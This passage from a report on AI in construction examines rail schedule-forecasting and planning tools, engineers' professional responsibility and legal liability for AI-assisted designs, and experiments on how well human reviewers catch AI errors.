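Network Rail estimates that savings of up to £30 million "could have been achieved" on the Great Western Main Line, mostly by warning the team of risks it had not noticed. That is about 1% of the combined value of the two trial projects. The announcement doesn't explain how the estimate was calculated.

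*Network Rail improves project forecasting and reduces overruns with nPlan*, a summary of the vendor's case study, adds that the forecast range contained the actual completion date and that activity forecasts were 75% accurate. The first result means little because the summary doesn't give the width of the range, and a wide enough range contains almost any date. The summary also doesn't define accuracy. If activities on this project were as punctual as those in nPlan's database, a person who always predicted "on time" would have been right about half the time.

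Another large user is the Transpennine Route Upgrade, a multibillion-pound improvement of the railway between Manchester and York. nPlan's *Using AI to de-risk delivery and build trust with passengers* credits the software with "potentially" avoiding £5 million in extra track access costs. Amratia's slides suggest that this figure is the sum of the cost of missing all 26 weekend and overnight closures in 2023 (about £2.6 million) and the cost of missing three longer closures (about £2.5 million). The software saved that much only if the project would have missed every one of these closures without it, which is very unlikely.

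The gain in speed is more believable. According to nPlan, the upgrade's staff could previously analyse each project once a month and the whole programme every three to six months. With the software, they ran 80 analyses in six months and can repeat one whenever a schedule changes.

No independent evaluation of nPlan's forecasts for Network Rail appears to be public, and Network Rail does not seem to have reported whether the software reached all its projects. The rail regulator ORR's *Review of how National Highways and Network Rail Manage Large Renewal Projects* (2026) analyses how estimates of cost and time change as projects mature. An evaluator could add nPlan's dated forecasts to such records and see which forecasts or estimates came closest to the outcome.

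Railway owners are still buying AI forecasting tools. East West Rail Company's *Provision of Artificial Intelligence Schedule Risk Analysis Tool* (2026) records a new licence, and Stotles, a procurement website, lists nPlan as the supplier and the value as about £3 million.

### One forecast, four interests

The forecast gives the footbridge a 64% chance of being finished within 15 weeks and an 80% chance within 19. A contractor bidding for the job would rather cite the 15-week figure, because a longer programme might lose it the contract. Once it has the job, it may prefer a later date that leaves room for mistakes.

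The owner wants to know about problems before the contractor decides to report them. Amratia advertises a view "beyond curated contractor reports". One American transit authority uses nPlan to test each monthly update of its contractor's schedule before accepting it, according to nPlan.

A funder deciding whether a project is worth its likely cost needs a forecast that the project's promoters haven't skewed. Yet nPlan also sells forecasts to promoters, to help them "get the green light you've been pushing for", and offers to help owners choose between bids. This doesn't mean that nPlan alters the numbers, but a promoter can commission several forecasts and show the funder only the most favourable. The funder could guard against this by choosing the schedule and commissioning its own forecast.

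The public usually sees a single completion date for a project. Network Rail's *Enhancements Delivery Plan England and Wales* (2026) lists the dates when improvements should be complete, which Network Rail must publish. Passengers could plan better if they also knew how likely each date was. But publishing the probability would be awkward for an owner, because a contractor who reads that the owner expects a delay has less reason to hurry.

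All four depend on the schedule that someone enters. If a contractor leaves out a difficult test, the software may not forecast the delay it causes. Two managers of the Transpennine upgrade explain in nPlan's *This one's for the 'lone nuts'* that suppliers must provide their own nPlan forecast of their chance of starting any major closure on time. That makes suppliers confront the risk early, but it also gives them a reason to adjust the schedule until the forecast looks good. The owner needs to check that a better forecast means the work is actually more likely to finish on time.

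### From a predicted delay to a decision

Suppose the contractor has booked a railway closure for the start of week 11 to lift the footbridge span. The forecast gives a 36% chance that the foundations or the span won't be ready.

One response is to add contingency, which is time or money held in reserve. The owner could keep 15 weeks in the contract but announce 19 to the public and set aside money for the extra four. The owner can decide this within its own budget but needs the funder's approval to exceed it. The contractor separately decides how much contingency to include in its price.

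Another response is to change the sequence of work. The contractor normally decides how to organise its crews, and might bring the steel order forward or add a second shift at the factory. The railway has to agree to any move of the lift to another weekend, and a structural engineer has to check any new sequence that leaves the span on a temporary support. Amratia reports that on another project, changing the sequence of commissioning and start-up avoided a potential delay of about two months.

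If the delay happens anyway, the parties may argue over who pays. Suppose the span is six weeks late and the contract charges the contractor £20,000 a week. The contractor replies that the owner approved the drawings two weeks late. If that caused two of the six weeks, the contractor owes £80,000 instead of £120,000. The forecast can't settle the dispute, because the claim depends on what caused this delay and which party accepted the risk. The person administering the contract usually assesses the claim first, and an adjudicator, arbitrator or court may make the final decision.

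Old forecasts can be evidence of what each side knew. A contractor who received a warning in March will find it harder to claim in June that the delay was a surprise, and so will an owner who saw the same warning and insisted on the original date. This could discourage both from running forecasts unless the contract requires them.

### Software that writes the schedule

nPlan's forecasts start from an existing plan. ALICE, made by the American company ALICE Technologies, generates alternative plans by varying the crews, equipment, materials and order of work.

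The contractors building the Colne Valley viaduct on HS2, a high-speed railway in England, had a schedule that took three years to write. Construction Management's *Bouygues/McAlpine JV tests HS2 sequencing with AI tool* describes how they used the AI tool ALICE to test changes to it, such as adding teams or having the piling teams work on Saturdays. The software produced dozens of options in ten minutes, according to ALICE Technologies' *Align JV optimizes HS2's Colne Valley viaduct construction sequencing and resources*. The contractors found ways to save more than four months on the finishing work and included them in the schedule. At Euston, another HS2 team found a way to cut 86 working days from the planned construction of a shaft, according to the press release *SCS JV Partners with ALICE Technologies to Expedite Project Delivery for HS2* (Construction Dive, 2023).

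These savings are differences between two plans. The consultancy McKinsey, which works with ALICE Technologies, reports larger savings, including a cut of about 40% in the baseline schedule of a data centre company. None of these accounts compares the new schedule with how long the work took.

A shorter schedule can also be riskier. Software often saves time by having crews work in parallel, and if five parallel activities each have an 80% chance of finishing on time, all five do so only 33% of the time. A contractor can estimate the added risk by running a forecast on the new schedule. nPlan now sells software that drafts schedules too, so some customers may get the schedule and the forecast from the same company, which would give them a less independent check.

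### Tracking progress in Hong Kong

Any forecast made during construction depends on knowing how much work is finished. Global Construction Review's *A thing AI's good for* (2026), an opinion piece by Morgan Hays, describes AI that compares each day's site photographs and scans with the original plan. A manual report can take a week to compile, by which time the site has changed. But a photograph of a finished wall may not show that the pipes behind it still need testing, so someone has to confirm which activities are complete.

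Quirke (2026) reports in *AtkinsRéalis-Arup joint venture to use AI on Hong Kong contracts* that Arup, an engineering firm, will use an AI agent in managing the programme for the second phase of Hong Kong's Hung Shui Kiu/Ha Tsuen development. The client is the government's Civil Engineering and Development Department. Arup announced the appointment only in August 2026, so there are no results yet.

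Daily alerts about delays could also lead managers to hurry crews, and the chairman of Hong Kong's Construction Industry Council blamed rushing for the site deaths of 2026. A more accurate forecast could therefore make a site more dangerous. Whoever decides whether to speed up the work should have to consult the safety officer and should be free to accept the delay.

### Who acts on the forecast

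On the Transpennine upgrade, nPlan's software proposes dates and ranks risks. Suppliers and the upgrade's own risk staff check both, and the forecasts are now a routine part of the reviews before a closure, according to nPlan's *How owners, contractors and government bodies are using AI* (2026). People still do much of the surrounding work. Network Rail appointed a joint venture of Arcadis and AtkinsRéalis to help manage the upgrade, including schedule monitoring and risk management, for up to £100 million over five years (Arcadis, 2026).

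The software advises. The contractor decides how to organise its work, the owner whether to accept the schedule, and the funder whether to provide more money. Each answers for its own decision, and Network Rail answers to its funders for the dates it has promised them. If a contract automatically cancelled a closure whenever the forecast fell below, say, 80%, the software would be making that decision, and the supplier would need a way to challenge a forecast built on the wrong schedule.

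## Who answers under the law and professional rules

In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to seal engineering plans before anyone builds from them. The seal identifies the engineer who is responsible for the work. When AI has drafted the plans, the profession has to decide how much that engineer must do before sealing them. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body, has considered such a case.

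### An AI-drafted report and an AI-assisted design

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an environmental engineer with two jobs for one client. The first was a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of data from a site the engineer had observed for more than a year. The second was to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had recently retired. The engineer used AI for both jobs, with drafting software that was unfamiliar and new to the market.

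For the report, the engineer gave the AI the client's information and asked for a draft. The engineer then checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases, changed some of the wording, and sealed the draft. The client found the report satisfactory but thought it read as if two people had written it. The engineer gave the AI-generated plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations. The engineer had not mentioned the use of AI in either document.

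The ethics board addressed whether it was ethical to use AI for the report, whether it was ethical to use it for the design, and whether the engineer had a duty to disclose its use.

The board found the work on the report partly ethical. The engineer knew the subject and had checked the draft much as one would check an intern's, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But the engineer had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had not cited the necessary technical sources. The board considered the upload equivalent to putting the information in the public domain, partly because the software was open-source. That reasoning is doubtful, because a firm can run open-source software on its own computers without sending the data anywhere.

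The board was harsher about the design. It found that using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had sealed the result without keeping "responsible charge" of it. The board said AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's, and that the engineer should have set constraints for the tool, challenged its recommendations and understood the results. It contrasted the case with an earlier one, in which an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting people with no experience design highways, and then offered services in an unfamiliar field. The engineer in the AI case was competent but had not applied that competence to the plans.

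The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. Its discussion argues that AI shaped both documents so much that the engineer should have credited it. But it formally concludes that the engineer had no duty to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it, although openness is good practice. A client who wants disclosure should therefore require it in the contract.

The opinion also does not settle whether a thorough check of the finished plans would have been enough. A careful review after drafting helped keep the report under the engineer's control. But for the design, the board relied on NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

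### Definitions of responsible charge

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) represents the licensing boards of the US states and territories. Its *Model Law* (2023) is a template, so an engineer's legal duties depend on what each state has adopted. The template defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. This kind of supervision is easier to picture when an engineer oversees a junior than when an engineer oversees an AI agent that makes hundreds of choices in a few minutes.

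A later edition, from August 2025, is more specific, according to Samsami's 2026 analysis of the rules on AI, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*. The edition doesn't mention AI, but it requires full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, including the ability to answer questions about the decisions made.

NSPE's *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion. The California Code of Regulations is more flexible. It lets the engineer either make the decisions or review and approve them, but requires the engineer to know enough about the project to do either. The engineer may be asked about the design criteria, the methods of analysis, the choice of materials and the cost of alternatives.

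In July 2025 North Carolina's licensing board, the Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, approved guidelines that apply the idea directly to AI. The guidelines require engineers to oversee all the data they give the AI and to be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. Engineers should also supervise both the work in progress and the final product.

### A beam the engineer can't explain

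Suppose an AI agent designs a steel-framed office. An engineer looks over the finished drawings, notices nothing odd and seals them. A licensing board later asks why a beam spanning 8 metres is 400 millimetres deep when 300 millimetres would be strong enough. The engineer replies that the software chose it and that every check passed.

A better answer would take only a few minutes to prepare. For a beam that carries an even load on simple supports:

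sag = 5wL⁴ / 384EI

Here w is the load per metre, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the steel and I measures the stiffness that comes from the section's shape. If the load is 15 kilonewtons per metre and E is 205 kilonewtons per square millimetre, a shallower beam with an I of 6,500 cm⁴ sags 60 millimetres, and the deeper beam, with an I of 12,500 cm⁴, sags 31 millimetres. If the limit is 1/250 of the span, or 32 millimetres, only the deeper beam passes.

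The agent therefore chose a suitable beam, but the engineer still wasn't in responsible charge. The table compares this engineer with a second one. The second engineer also saw the design only after the agent had finished it, but then checked it thoroughly and can explain the choice of beam. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, not rulings.

| Definition | Brief review, can't explain the beam | Thorough review at the end, can explain it |
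|---|---|---|
| NCEES model law, 2023 edition | Probably fails | Unclear |
| 2025 edition, as Samsami reports it | Fails | Probably passes |
| NSPE | Fails | Fails |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Fails | Probably fails |
| California Code of Regulations | Fails | Probably passes |

The first engineer does badly under every definition, so the disagreement is about the second. NSPE's position has a practical advantage, because an engineer who sets the loads, the column grid and the limits on sag before the agent starts can prevent mistakes that are hard to see in finished drawings. But if the second engineer understands the design and is free to change any of it, the public is not obviously less safe. A test based on knowledge of the design and the power to change it seems more useful than one based on when the engineer joined the work.

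North Carolina's demand that engineers be able to reproduce AI output is reasonable for one beam. It is harder to apply to a whole building, because two competent engineers would rarely choose the same layout, and an AI agent may produce a different one each time. Almost nobody could comply if "reproduce" meant arriving at the same design, so a more workable reading is that the engineer must be able to show, without AI, that this design meets the requirements. Ordinary analysis software would presumably still be allowed.

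The engineer also has to be able to prove all this. North Carolina's general rule on responsible charge puts the burden of proof on the licensee, who must keep calculations, drawings and other records, according to NC Construction News' *Law*. The AI guidelines also call for records of data inputs, assessments of the tool and validation. A log of which options the agent rejected, and why, would help an engineer answer the question about the beam months later.

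### Policy statements and proposed changes

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at its August 2025 annual meeting, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). Under the statement, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, must not use AI to work outside their competence, and must check its outputs independently before using them. NCEES also asks state boards to write their own guidance. The statement has no legal force by itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January 2026 and told them in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) that the state had not adopted it into law or rule.

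The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) takes a similar view in Policy Statement 573. According to Samsami, who consulted the statement in August 2026, ASCE's board adopted it in July 2024, and it holds that AI cannot replace the professional judgment of a licensed engineer. Like the NCEES statement, it is a professional body's policy, so an engineer who ignored it would not automatically break the law.

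Two proposals in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would affect AI-assisted work, although neither mentions AI. One would define a seal as a statement that the professional is "in responsible control" of the document. An engineer who sealed an AI-generated design without understanding it would be making a false statement about their role, even if the design was sound.

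The other proposal would add the condition assessment and evaluation of structures to the definition of engineering practice. The task force behind it distinguishes this work from routine inspection, which certified inspectors typically do and which needs less engineering judgment. Under that distinction, an inspector could use software to mark and measure cracks in a bridge, but a licensed engineer would have to decide how the cracks affect its strength. NCEES's directors endorsed both proposals. If the annual meeting approved them, a committee would still have to write them into the model law, and states would have to adopt them.

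### The EU AI Act

American rules mostly regulate the engineer, whereas the European Union's AI Act regulates the AI system according to its intended purpose. The Act bans a few uses, imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on those it classes as high-risk, and requires transparency about some of the rest. Samsami explains how the Act applies to construction after amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026.

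On Samsami's reading, the Act does not class software that assesses the condition of a bridge or building as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't include structures, design or inspection. A program that wrongly rates a cracked girder as sound could therefore not be subject to the Act's strictest duties, even though the mistake might kill people.

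The program's classification may depend on how its output is used. If the same program closed the bridge to traffic automatically, a regulator could argue that it was a safety component in the management of road traffic. An owner who first used the program for advice and later let it close the bridge would need to reconsider the classification.

The Act covers work allocation more clearly. Annex III includes systems that assign tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that chooses workers by their past speed or reliability fits this description, but one that sends the nearest available crane crew to a job may not. The Act exempts some listed systems from high-risk status if they pose little risk, but not if they profile individuals.

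The same part of the list covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If Hong Kong's contractors operated in the EU, a system that combined managers' observations with sensor data to score each worker's risk would almost certainly be high-risk. A camera that sounds an alarm when anyone stands behind a reversing compactor is less clearly high-risk, because it need not identify or assess anyone. That could change if the contractor stored the alerts under workers' names and used them in appraisals.

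Employers have time to prepare because the July amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, those duties apply from 2 August 2028.

The ban on inferring workers' emotions has applied since 2 February 2025, with an exception for medical or safety reasons and a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Samsami considers it unresolved whether a system that detects fatigue in a machine's cab qualifies for the exception. However, Recital 18 of the 2024 Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from its notion of emotion, and gives the example of detecting tiredness in professional drivers to prevent accidents. Recitals are not binding, but they guide interpretation, so a simple fatigue alarm is unlikely to be banned. A system that also judged whether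 the operator was angry or bored would be much riskier for the employer.

### One platform with five agents

Samsami uses a hypothetical example to show why a contractor has to classify each function separately. A contractor repairing highway bridges buys one AI platform from one supplier and uses five of the platform's agents.

| Agent | Position under the EU AI Act | Main US constraint that Samsami identifies |
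|---|---|---|
| Checks specifications and documents | Transparency duties | None specific to this agent |
| Assesses the condition of structures from images | Outside the high-risk category | Bridge inspection rules and responsible charge |
| Assigns workers and scores subcontractors | High-risk | None specific to this agent |
| Checks protective equipment and infers fatigue | High-risk, with a possible ban on the fatigue function | None specific to this agent |
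| Forecasts schedule and cost | No duties | None |

Samsami counts five different regulatory positions and concludes that a contractor who classified the platform only once would get four-fifths of it wrong. But that count combines European and American law, and a bridge project would not normally be subject to both. Under the EU Act alone, the inspection and forecasting agents are not high-risk, while two others are. A contractor who called the whole platform high-risk would be wrong about three of the five agents.

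Whether the third agent is high-risk also depends on whom it scores. The profiling rule protects natural persons, and a subcontractor is often a company. A score based on a firm's late deliveries may therefore be treated differently from one based on how quickly each of its electricians works.

The main argument still holds. A single approval for the whole platform would either apply unnecessary duties to the forecasting agent or leave out the duties that apply to worker scoring. Samsami recommends that contractors record a classification, a date and a responsible person for each function before using it.

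Legal classification is also a poor guide to engineering risk. A contractor that checked its AI agents only where the EU Act required it would examine the worker-scoring agent closely and might neglect the crack-detection agent. In the United States, the team leader rule for bridge inspections gives some protection against this.

### Guidance for surveyors and European engineers

Professional bodies can impose duties that the EU Act leaves out. According to Samsami, the RICS standard on AI became mandatory for its members and regulated firms on 9 March 2026. It makes a named surveyor responsible and also requires AI risk registers, in which a firm records what could go wrong. A surveyor may be able to judge whether a single valuation or cost estimate is sound, but the firm is better placed to notice when the same tool makes similar mistakes on several projects.

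The *Advice Note on AI* (July 2026) from Engineers Europe, a federation of engineering associations, focuses on the individual engineer. In many European countries, engineers have the authority to certify or approve work within their competence. According to the note, this responsibility is personal and engineers cannot delegate it to a tool. The note advises them to treat AI outputs as preliminary and verify them, because a model can give wrong answers that sound certain or perform poorly when information is incomplete.

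Under both documents, a person must answer for the result. RICS can hold its members to a mandatory standard, while Engineers Europe offers advice to a profession that national laws regulate. The RICS approach deals better with an engineer's lack of influence over their employer. An engineer can promise to verify every output, but the firm usually decides how many projects they have to check each week.

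### Whether one person should answer

There are good reasons to keep one named engineer answerable. The owner, the contractor and the licensing board all know whom to ask. An engineer who can lose their licence also has a strong reason to check the work and to resist a client who wants to rush the drawings. If responsibility were split among the person who wrote the prompt, the person who ran the analysis and the software supplier, each might assume that another had checked the loads.

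This argument is stronger when AI agents pass work to one another. Suppose an inspection agent misses corrosion and rates a bridge deck too highly, and a forecasting agent then postpones the repair based on that rating. The person in charge of forecasts may handle the schedule correctly and never question the rating. Samsami therefore argues that someone must be responsible for the connections between agents as well as for the agents.

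The main objection is that the named person may have had no real control over the decision. Samsami cites research by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which found that human oversight of algorithms often gives responsibility to people who lack the information, time or authority to exercise it. Their signature then makes the system look safer than it is.

Simple arithmetic can show whether an engineer has enough time to review a design. Suppose an agent designs a building with 400 beams and the firm allows one eight-hour day for review, or 72 seconds per beam. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, the engineer can check only 48 beams, or 12% of them. But if the beams fall into 30 groups, each with the same span and loads, checking one beam from each group takes five hours. That leaves three hours to confirm that the groups are correct and to examine the layout, supports and connections.

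Samsami recommends stating review capacity as a number in this way so that an auditor can test it. A number is a better requirement than a promise of "human review", which a firm could satisfy with 72-second glances. But it is only a minimum, because an engineer can spend 10 minutes on a beam and still miss a wrong load.

Licensing law partly addresses the objection, since an engineer is not supposed to seal a design, and so take responsibility for it, without control over the work. In practice, a junior engineer may find it hard to refuse when the employer has promised the drawings by Friday. The NCEES model law provides separate grounds for disciplining individuals and firms, so a state that adopts those provisions can also act against the employer. A licensing board that investigates a bad AI design should ask who set the deadline and chose the tool, as well as who applied the seal.

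In a separate position statement, NSPE says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This makes sense for a company that sells software specifically to size beams or rate bridges. It is harder to apply to the developers of a general language model, who may not know that anyone is using it for structural design. The engineering firm that connects the model to an analysis program is closer to the design decision.

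Having a named engineer is still worthwhile as long as the engineer can reject the design and has the time and information to judge it. The firm should be accountable for providing those conditions, because without them a second signature only gives the firm another person to blame.

### Who pays when a design fails

ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a report for American engineering firms, states that the licensed engineer remains responsible for engineering decisions however a project uses AI. A licensing board can discipline that engineer even if nobody has suffered a loss. Who pays for any damage is a separate matter that depends on contracts, insurance and the law of negligence, and several parties may share the cost.

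Suppose the client in the groundwater case had missed the errors in the plans, built the new infrastructure and then spent $2 million correcting it. Suppose also that a court held the engineer's firm responsible for 50% of the loss for its cursory review, the software supplier for 30% for a known fault, and the client for 20% for supplying wrong ground levels.

The client would bear its own $400,000 and might recover the other $1.6 million from the firm, with which it had a contract. The firm could then ask the supplier for its $600,000 share. But if the software licence limited the supplier's liability to $50,000, the firm would pay $1.55 million, although it was to blame for only $1 million of the loss.

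The firm's contract with the client might also cap the firm's liability. With a cap of $1 million, the client would recover that amount and bear the other $1 million itself. The firm would collect $50,000 from the supplier and bear the remaining $950,000. These figures are simplified, because courts differ in how they divide fault and which limits they enforce. Still, they show why a firm should read the software licence before it agrees to a client's terms.

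The engineer who sealed the plans might not pay any of this personally, since an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence and carries insurance. In some places the client could also sue the engineer directly. Either way, the engineer could lose their licence.

Injured members of the public have no contract with the supplier, so its licence may not bind them. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by defective software will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so it would be little help to a company whose warehouse needed repairs.

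Samsami reports that the European Construction Industry Federation opposes new layers of liability where existing law is enforced, as long as human experts can document, audit and trace the use of AI. This condition matters because existing law will work badly if nobody can reconstruct what the software did.

In a negligence claim, a court usually asks whether the engineer showed the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the profession. It is unclear how much an engineer must check an AI-generated design to meet that standard. A court might treat the NCEES statement or a state's guidelines as evidence of good practice, even where they are not binding. As the tools improve, a client might also argue that a competent engineer would have used AI to look for an error that the defendant missed.

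Another open question is when a supplier owes a duty to people who rely on its software's output. A company that advertises that its software can produce code-compliant designs has a weaker argument against such a duty than one that sells a general chatbot and warns against engineering use. But a warning may not protect the company if it knows that customers routinely ignore it.

Causation may be the hardest point to prove. The client has to show whether a wrong dimension came from its own data, the engineer's instructions, the model or the program that connected them. Running the same request again may produce a different design, especially if the supplier has since updated the model. Without a record of the original inputs, outputs and software version, the engineer who sealed the plans may be unable to show that the error began elsewhere.

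## How well people catch AI errors

Nearly all the rules in the previous section rely on a person to review the AI's output. The protection this gives depends on how often the reviewer notices mistakes.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a bridge inspector makes an error of commission by ordering a repair because software marked a scratch in the paint as a crack. The inspector makes an error of omission by walking past a cracked weld because the software did not mark it. On a bridge, the second error is usually more dangerous, and it is harder to discover because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

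People can also reject good advice, often because they have learned from false alarms to ignore a system. This might happen to the compactor driver in Hong Kong.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its reliability on the task justifies. If an AI plan checker is right 99% of the time about smoke alarms and 70% about staircases, a reviewer with calibrated trust would spot-check the alarms and measure every staircase. The reviewer needs an error rate for each type of task to do this, but Samsami finds that suppliers of construction AI publish no failure rates.

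### An experiment with planted errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a suggested value, and had to say whether the value was right. The researchers had written the suggestions. The first three were either all right or all wrong. Four of the last seven were wrong, and the researchers scored participants only on those seven.

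Participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. This is a modest score, since someone who rejected all seven without reading them would have scored 57%.

Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Each figure is based on only a few tables. In engineering, the first type would be like a mistyped span, the second like a load taken from the wrong row of a table, and the third like using a clause that does not apply to the structure. Engineers know their codes better than these participants knew emissions rules, so they would probably catch more than 31% of the third type, but it would still be the hardest to catch.

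Beck and colleagues also required some participants, chosen at random, to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than the others did. They also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66%). In engineering, accepting a weak beam is worse than rejecting a sound one, because it may kill people rather than waste an hour. A checker who has to redesign whatever they reject has a reason to accept it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them.

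Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but also rejected more correct values. On average, participants spent 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. A firm would therefore learn little about which errors its reviewers had noticed by logging how long they spend on each item.

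The participants were paid online workers with no professional stake in the answers. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people less accurate. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, whereas a good engineering tool might be wrong once in a hundred times. A reviewer who has just seen 99 correct answers may check the next one less carefully.

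### Experts who could silence the AI

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people with more expertise and more to lose. Its 23 participants were experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. Over 24 matches, the researchers recorded 387 decisions about whether to delegate to an AI and 1,440 about whether to adopt its answer.

On some questions, an AI teammate could answer before anyone had seen what it would say, which is a small-scale version of an AI taking over a decision. An early wrong answer lost the team five points and shut it out of the question. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI, and eight of the nine teams scored more by doing so than they would have by leaving it on. But they chose the best moment only 9% of the time, and 73% of the decisions came too late. The experts could usually tell that an AI was unreliable, but often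 only after it had lost them points, and on a construction site a similar delay could lead to an injury.

For other questions, the AI only advised. The team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, before giving a final answer.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
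| The better of its two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams of people and AIs did better than either did alone. They switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. They missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one.

The 1.7% overstates how careful the experts were, because it covers only cases in which they already had the right answer. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in one, and it adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. By these figures, teams with no firm view of their own accepted a wrong AI answer in about 13% of all decisions. An engineer who approves an unfamiliar design is in much the same position as those teams.

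Quiz answers are also easier to check than most engineering work. A player may recognise a name they couldn't recall, but nobody can tell at a glance that a foundation design is correct. Gor and colleagues had writers produce questions that would expose different weaknesses in people and AI, which favours teamwork. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. Players might have less to add to stronger models.

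### Better than people, worse than the best

Reviews of many experiments give a less favourable picture of teamwork. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared people working with AI with whichever of the two did better alone. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

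*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people and AI working together did worse on average, with an effect of −0.23. The combination gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better. It also did worse in tasks that involved decisions but better in creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

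*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, draws on far more results. Across 1,955 of them, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

Both findings can hold for the same task. Suppose an image model judges 95 of 100 photographs correctly, and an inspector working alone judges 80 correctly. The inspector then reviews the model's verdicts and overrules eight, correcting two errors and introducing six. The final score is 95 + 2 − 6 = 91, which is higher than the inspector's own score but lower than the model's.

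An average score is not enough reason to remove the inspector, because it gives every mistake the same weight. The two mistakes that the inspector caught might have been missed cracks in a critical weld, while the six new ones were false alarms. Before using the model without review, an owner also needs a test showing that it is better than the inspector on that type of bridge. Results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any one task. Still, a review step can reduce accuracy, and this will probably happen more often as models improve.

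### How far the results apply to engineers

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in AI output and counted how many of them engineers, bridge inspectors or construction managers caught. Seattle's plan reviewers made their own decisions before they saw the software's verdicts, so that test measured the software rather than the reviewers' ability to catch its errors. Only one bridge engineer reviewed an agent's written reasons, approving nearly all of them, so that result may not generalize.

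Studies of other professions disagree on whether experts show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 user studies of AI assistance. Findings on this bias differed even among studies of systems that recommended a single option. Experts can often judge a case from the raw data, as a doctor can from a patient's records, so they depend less on the AI's explanation of its recommendation.

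A bridge inspector within arm's length of the steel can judge a reported crack by looking, so the failure rates of online workers probably overstate how often the inspector would accept a crack that isn't there. Those rates may be a better guide to how often an engineer would miss errors in a finished computer model of a building, which can't be judged by looking. Neither comparison is precise enough to supply a catch rate for a safety plan, so a firm would have to measure its own.

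### Why complex work is harder to check

People are less likely to check an AI's output when it is more complex, according to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that Samsami cites. Automation bias is also stronger when checking takes effort. One explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which people skipped independent checks most when their mental workload was high.

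The counts from the first section show how quickly the work grows. The beam had 10 cues and 2 links between acts, which makes 12 things to check, and the railway bridge had 28 cues and 10 links, which makes 38. If a reviewer handles each one correctly 99% of the time, and the slips are independent, the chance of getting through the whole job without a slip is:

beam: 0.99¹² = 89%

bridge: 0.99³⁸ = 68%

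The real difference is probably larger, because links are easier to overlook than cues. A reviewer could correctly confirm the crane's capacity and the hours of the railway closure without asking whether a slow demolition would leave enough time for the lift.

The reviewing engineer may also know less than the system. An AI agent can apply a foreign design code that the engineer has never used, and write about it as fluently as about one the engineer knows. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that users who have no way to check advice in a particular field can do little to judge it.

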